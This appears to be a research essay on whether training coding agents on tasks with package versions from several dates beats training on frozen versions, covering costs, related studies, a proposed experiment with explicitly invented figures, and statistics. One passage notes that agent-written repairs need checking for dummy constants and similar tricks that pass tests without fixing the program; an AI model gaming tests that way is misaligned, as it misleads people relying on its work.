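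That rule, as Qwen describes it, wouldn't stop an agent from installing a later release of the project it is repairing. In the edit_only task, the command `pip install Django==4.1` contains neither a repository link nor a forbidden word. A date-filtered mirror would hide that release. In an upgrade task, the mirror has to offer newer packages, so the builder would set a later cutoff for the dependencies and keep the old cutoff for the project's own releases.

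### A working solution for every variant

Each variant needs the same checks as an ordinary task, so the reference patch must pass in every one of them.

These checks multiply quickly. For 1,000 tasks at one date, running the tests without and with the patch, five times each, takes

1,000 × 2 × 5 × 1 = 10,000 test runs.

Using four dates per task takes 40,000 runs instead of 10,000. If a run lasts three minutes, that is 2,000 machine-hours instead of 500, a small difference for a large developer. Training itself needn't take more compute, because the builder can spread the same number of rollouts over more images.

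Building the images could cost more than checking them. At OpenSWE's average of about $20 per environment, three extra images for each of 1,000 tasks would add $60,000. The actual cost should be lower, since the builder can change only the date in each recipe and reuse the rest.

A more serious problem is that the checks discard the most instructive variants, in which the newer packages break the old code. To keep these variants, the builder has to add a compatibility patch, a separate patch that makes the old code work with the newer packages. The combined patches then serve as the reference solution for that date.

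The builder can apply the compatibility patch before the agent starts, so that the agent only has to fix the original bug. If the builder leaves the patch out, the agent also has to fix the incompatibility, which gives it practice with a project whose code no longer matches its packages.

The repairs may be short, as they usually were in TimeMachine-bench. A strong agent could write most of them, but someone would still have to check them for dummy constants and similar tricks that pass the tests without restoring the program.

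### Training that involves packages

Nobody seems to have trained a coding agent on the same tasks with several package versions and compared it with one trained on frozen versions. *ReCode* is closest in subject. It used interface changes from the release notes of libraries such as NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. GPT-4 wrote matching code for the old and new versions, and experts checked the pairs. In each of the roughly 2,000 training examples, the model received the old code and a description of the change and had to write the new code.

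The reward measured how closely the answer's text resembled the expected code, provided the syntax was valid. Training with this reward raised the later test score by 7.4 points, compared with 1.1 for a simpler reward that required an exact match. With exact matching, all the answers to a hard example tend to score the same, so GRPO has no differences in score to learn from.

The researchers then tested the models on CodeUpdateArena, a set of programming problems built on invented changes to real Python packages. The models couldn't have seen these changes in pretraining, and each prompt described the relevant one. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's success rate rose from 67.3% to 74.6% with GRPO and to 78.7% with DAPO, a modified form of GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised it to only 69.4%. On general programming problems, reinforcement learning lowered the model's score by about two points,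 while supervised fine-tuning lowered it by more than eleven.

Before training, the model often ignored the description of the change. For example, it overlooked that an altered sine function took angles in gradians. After training, it used such descriptions more reliably, which is good evidence that practice can make a model rely less on memory. But the prompt always described the change, so the model never had to detect one or look it up. The researchers also didn't train a comparison model by reinforcement learning on ordinary code, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning in general.

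Zhang and colleagues, who trained the environment-building model DockSmith, studied a different question, whether practice in setting up projects helps models repair them. They fine-tuned models on records of successful repairs and added varying amounts of environment-building work, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes).

With equal amounts of building and repair, scores rose by 2.25 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.09 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gained most, 3.37 points, when there was half as much building as repair. Twice as much building as repair slightly lowered both SWE-bench scores.

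Every run used the same amount of repair data, so a model given an equal mix of repair and building data trained on twice as many tokens as one given only repair data. Some of its gain could come from the extra training. But adding more building data didn't always help, so the amount of data can't explain all the results.

During the tests, DockSmith resolved 52.7% of its logic errors, up from 44.0% for the model it started from. But it resolved only 41.2% of environment errors, such as missing packages and wrong paths, down from 45.8%. Practice in building environments evidently doesn't guarantee better recovery from environment problems. Because DockSmith was trained with supervised fine-tuning and tested in containers that other people had prepared, the results don't show how reinforcement learning with changing versions would affect an agent.

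### Training with changing tools and surroundings

Studies of tool use come closer to the right comparison, because researchers can vary the conditions while keeping the amount of training fixed. *AgentRobustBench* compares a public 3-billion-parameter model, trained by GRPO on 4,000 clean examples, with one trained the same way on 3,984 examples with alterations such as typing errors, duplicate tool names and misleading descriptions. Accuracy under disturbed conditions rose from 40.4% to 46.3%, and accuracy under clean conditions hardly changed (63.8% and 64.3%).

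The benefit extended partly to runtime errors, which the altered examples didn't include. Failures after such errors fell from 808 to 702. The model gave up in 240 cases instead of 380, but made slightly more wrong calls.

These errors are temporary, even the one stating that a parameter is no longer valid, which resembles a breaking change in a package. The model earns credit by calling the correct tool again, and its wrong calls were typically retries with slightly different arguments. After a real breaking change, however, an agent may need to use different arguments. The experiment therefore shows that varied training can make a model more persistent, but not that it helps the model adapt to a changed interface. Each test also involved a single request, with no repository to repair.

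Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, changed the interface while keeping the tasks the same. They rewrote a set of tools in up to 31 ways, for example by renaming them, merging several into one or splitting one action over several calls. To check each version, they translated known correct actions into the new form and confirmed that they had the same effect. This corresponds to running the reference patch in every variant. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending only on the interface.

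Copies of a 4-billion-parameter model were then trained on either the original interface or a mixture of interface versions. Reinforcement learning on the original interface alone removed little of the model's sensitivity to interface changes. Training on the mixture reduced that sensitivity without lowering the score on the original interface. The benefit extended to new combinations of the changes used in training, but not to new kinds of change.

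This is the strongest reason to expect training with varied package versions to help, but it also suggests the benefit may be limited. An agent that has practised with renamed functions may still fail when a function keeps its name but returns a different type. Package changes can also be harder to notice. The model in this study received a description of its current tools, whereas a coding agent may have to discover what changed.

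In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant variety in training helps. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning in one text-based environment, adding details unrelated to the goal, such as the colour of a wall, to half of the training attempts. They then tested it in three environments that it hadn't trained in during this stage. The table gives average success in those three.

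| Trained on | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with added details |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

Ordinary training made the model worse elsewhere in all three cases, and the added details recovered some of the loss. The relative improvements over ordinary training were 7.0%, 33.4% and 5.7%. The results are averages of three training runs, so they are more reliable than a single comparison.

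The study applies only indirectly to packages, because the added details taught the model to ignore things, while an agent facing a new pandas release has to notice the version and act on it. The study also suggests that almost any variety might improve an agent's performance under new conditions, which makes it harder to test whether varying package versions in particular helps.

### The missing experiment

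The experiment starts with two copies of one model and a set of tasks that the builder has validated with package versions from several dates. One copy trains on each task with only the versions from the task's original date. The other trains on the same tasks, but each group of rollouts uses the versions from one of the validated dates. Both copies use the same harness, reward and total computing time.

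After training, both agents attempt the same tasks with package versions from the original date and again with versions from a later date. The tasks come from projects that neither agent saw during training, and the prompts don't mention versions. The evaluator also records how often each agent checks what is installed. DepBench and TimeMachine-bench could be used as additional tests, but they contain only upgrade problems, so they can't measure how well the agents do when nothing has changed.

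Suppose the results are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Training | Original date | Later date | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen versions | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
| Varied versions | 58% | 50% | 8 points |

Varied training reduces the drop by 10 points. It costs 2 points at the original date and gains 8 at the later one.

The evaluator should report all four scores, because the drop alone can mislead. An agent that scored 50% and then 42% would also drop by only 8 points, but it would do no better than the frozen agent at the later date and much worse at the original one.

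The starting model should take the same tests, which would show how much of the drop existed before reinforcement learning.

### How many tasks and training runs

With 500 tasks and one attempt per task under each condition, a simple estimate treats the four scores as independent. The standard error of the 10-point difference is then

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.42 × 0.58 + 0.58 × 0.42 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 500] ≈ 4.4 points.

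The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 19 points. This is enough to suggest a benefit but leaves its size very uncertain.

The scores aren't independent, because a hard task tends to be hard for both agents at both dates. If the correlation between any two outcomes on the same task is 0.5, the standard error falls to 3.1 points and the interval narrows to between 4 and 16. A real analysis would calculate the difference for each task and estimate the standard error from the spread of those differences.

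Neither interval accounts for random variation between training runs. *SERA* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as highly unstable and sensitive to random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run. Suppose a new seed typically changes an agent's drop by 3 points. With one training run per method, the standard error rises to 5.3 points and the interval includes zero. With three runs per method, the standard error is about 4.0 points and the interval runs from roughly 2 to 18. So few runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between them, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

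An agent's results also vary when it repeats the same task. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that separates this variation from the effect of a changed repository. The researchers rewrote the code of 54 repair tasks without changing what it did, for example by swapping the branches of a condition or adding code that never runs. For each task, each agent attempted the original 20 times and each of 20 rewritten versions once.

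Success fell by up to 6.7 points, a statistically significant drop in 6 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. For a single task, even 20 attempts on each side of the comparison could detect only changes of about 25 points or more. A single failure after an update is therefore almost no evidence that the update caused it.

The same method would work with package dates. For each task, the agent would make 20 attempts at the original date and one at each of 20 later dates. Spreading the attempts this way gives the most precise estimate of the average effect for a given number of attempts. Validating 50 tasks at 20 later dates would take 10,000 test runs, the same number as validating 1,000 tasks at one date.

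Mahmud and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling the attempts while keeping the 54 tasks fixed. The intervals show how precisely they measured the effect on those tasks, not how it might differ on others. An evaluator who wants to know about coding tasks in general should therefore use more tasks and make fewer attempts at each, for the same total number of attempts.

### Other explanations for a difference

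Training on varied package versions also makes the data more varied, which could help for reasons unrelated to packages. Qwen trained models on the same amount of data with different numbers of tool-call formats, and scores on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of formats. To control for this, a third copy of the model could train with frozen packages but with the surrounding code rewritten, much as in the test by Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues. If the copy trained on varied versions did better than the third copy at the later date, general variety would be a less likely explanation for the improvement.

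Knowledge of newer interfaces is harder to separate from good habits. Both copies start with the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain a difference between them. But the copy trained on varied versions may learn the pandas 2 interface during training and do well on pandas 2 tests without learning to check versions. The test should therefore include packages and kinds of change absent from training, preferably from releases later than the model's knowledge cutoff.

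Results also depend on how common a change is. *Bridge* tested whether models could name the replacement for an old function, and all of them did much worse on replacements that few projects had made. An evaluator should report rare and common changes separately, or use invented ones, as in CodeUpdateArena. It would also help to run a further test in which both agents are told which versions are installed and given the relevant documentation. If the frozen agent then catches up, the varied agent's advantage probably lay in finding that information.

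Unsolvable variants would waste part of the varied copy's computing time in training, and in the test they would lower both later scores and hide part of any difference between them. A working reference solution for each date prevents most of this, but the evaluator also has to exclude container crashes. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists such crashes among the causes of corrupted rewards when agents train in ordinary harnesses.

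The benefit of training depended on the harness. The same model gained 5.8 points on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code and 9.4 in OpenCode. Repeating the experiment in a second harness would show whether the result holds more widely.

### Keeping training frozen and adding lookup tools

Even if the experiment came out as in the invented table, a developer might reasonably keep training frozen. Varied training gains 8 points on tasks whose packages have changed and loses 2 on the rest. If a share p of users' tasks involves such changes, the gains and losses balance when

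8p = 2(1 − p), or p = 20%.

When the share is below one task in five, the frozen agent solves more tasks overall. The later-date tests would probably include older and less well-maintained projects than most users have, so the benefit in ordinary work could also be smaller than 8 points.

A lookup tool may provide the same benefit with less effort. If it raised the frozen agent's score at the later date from 42% to 50%, that agent would match the varied agent at that date and still score higher at the original date. The developer could add the tool to an existing model and update the tool on the day of a release, without making the training reward less reliable. YUL's registry check already corrects most outdated version numbers, and Luo and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's score on DepBench with written instructions alone.

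But the agent still has to use the information a tool supplies well. The untrained model in *ReCode* overlooked changes described in its prompt, and DeepSeek sometimes rejected YUL's corrections. A registry check also can't show that an old test has become wrong, which is why the repairs to ArcadeDB failed. Training on varied versions might teach an agent to use the tool better, in which case the two remedies would work best together.

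The experiment can test this with little extra work by running both agents at the later date with and without the lookup tool. If the frozen agent with the tool does as well as the varied agent with it, the developer can skip validating thousands of extra images. If the varied agent still does better, the difference is how much varied training adds beyond access to current information.
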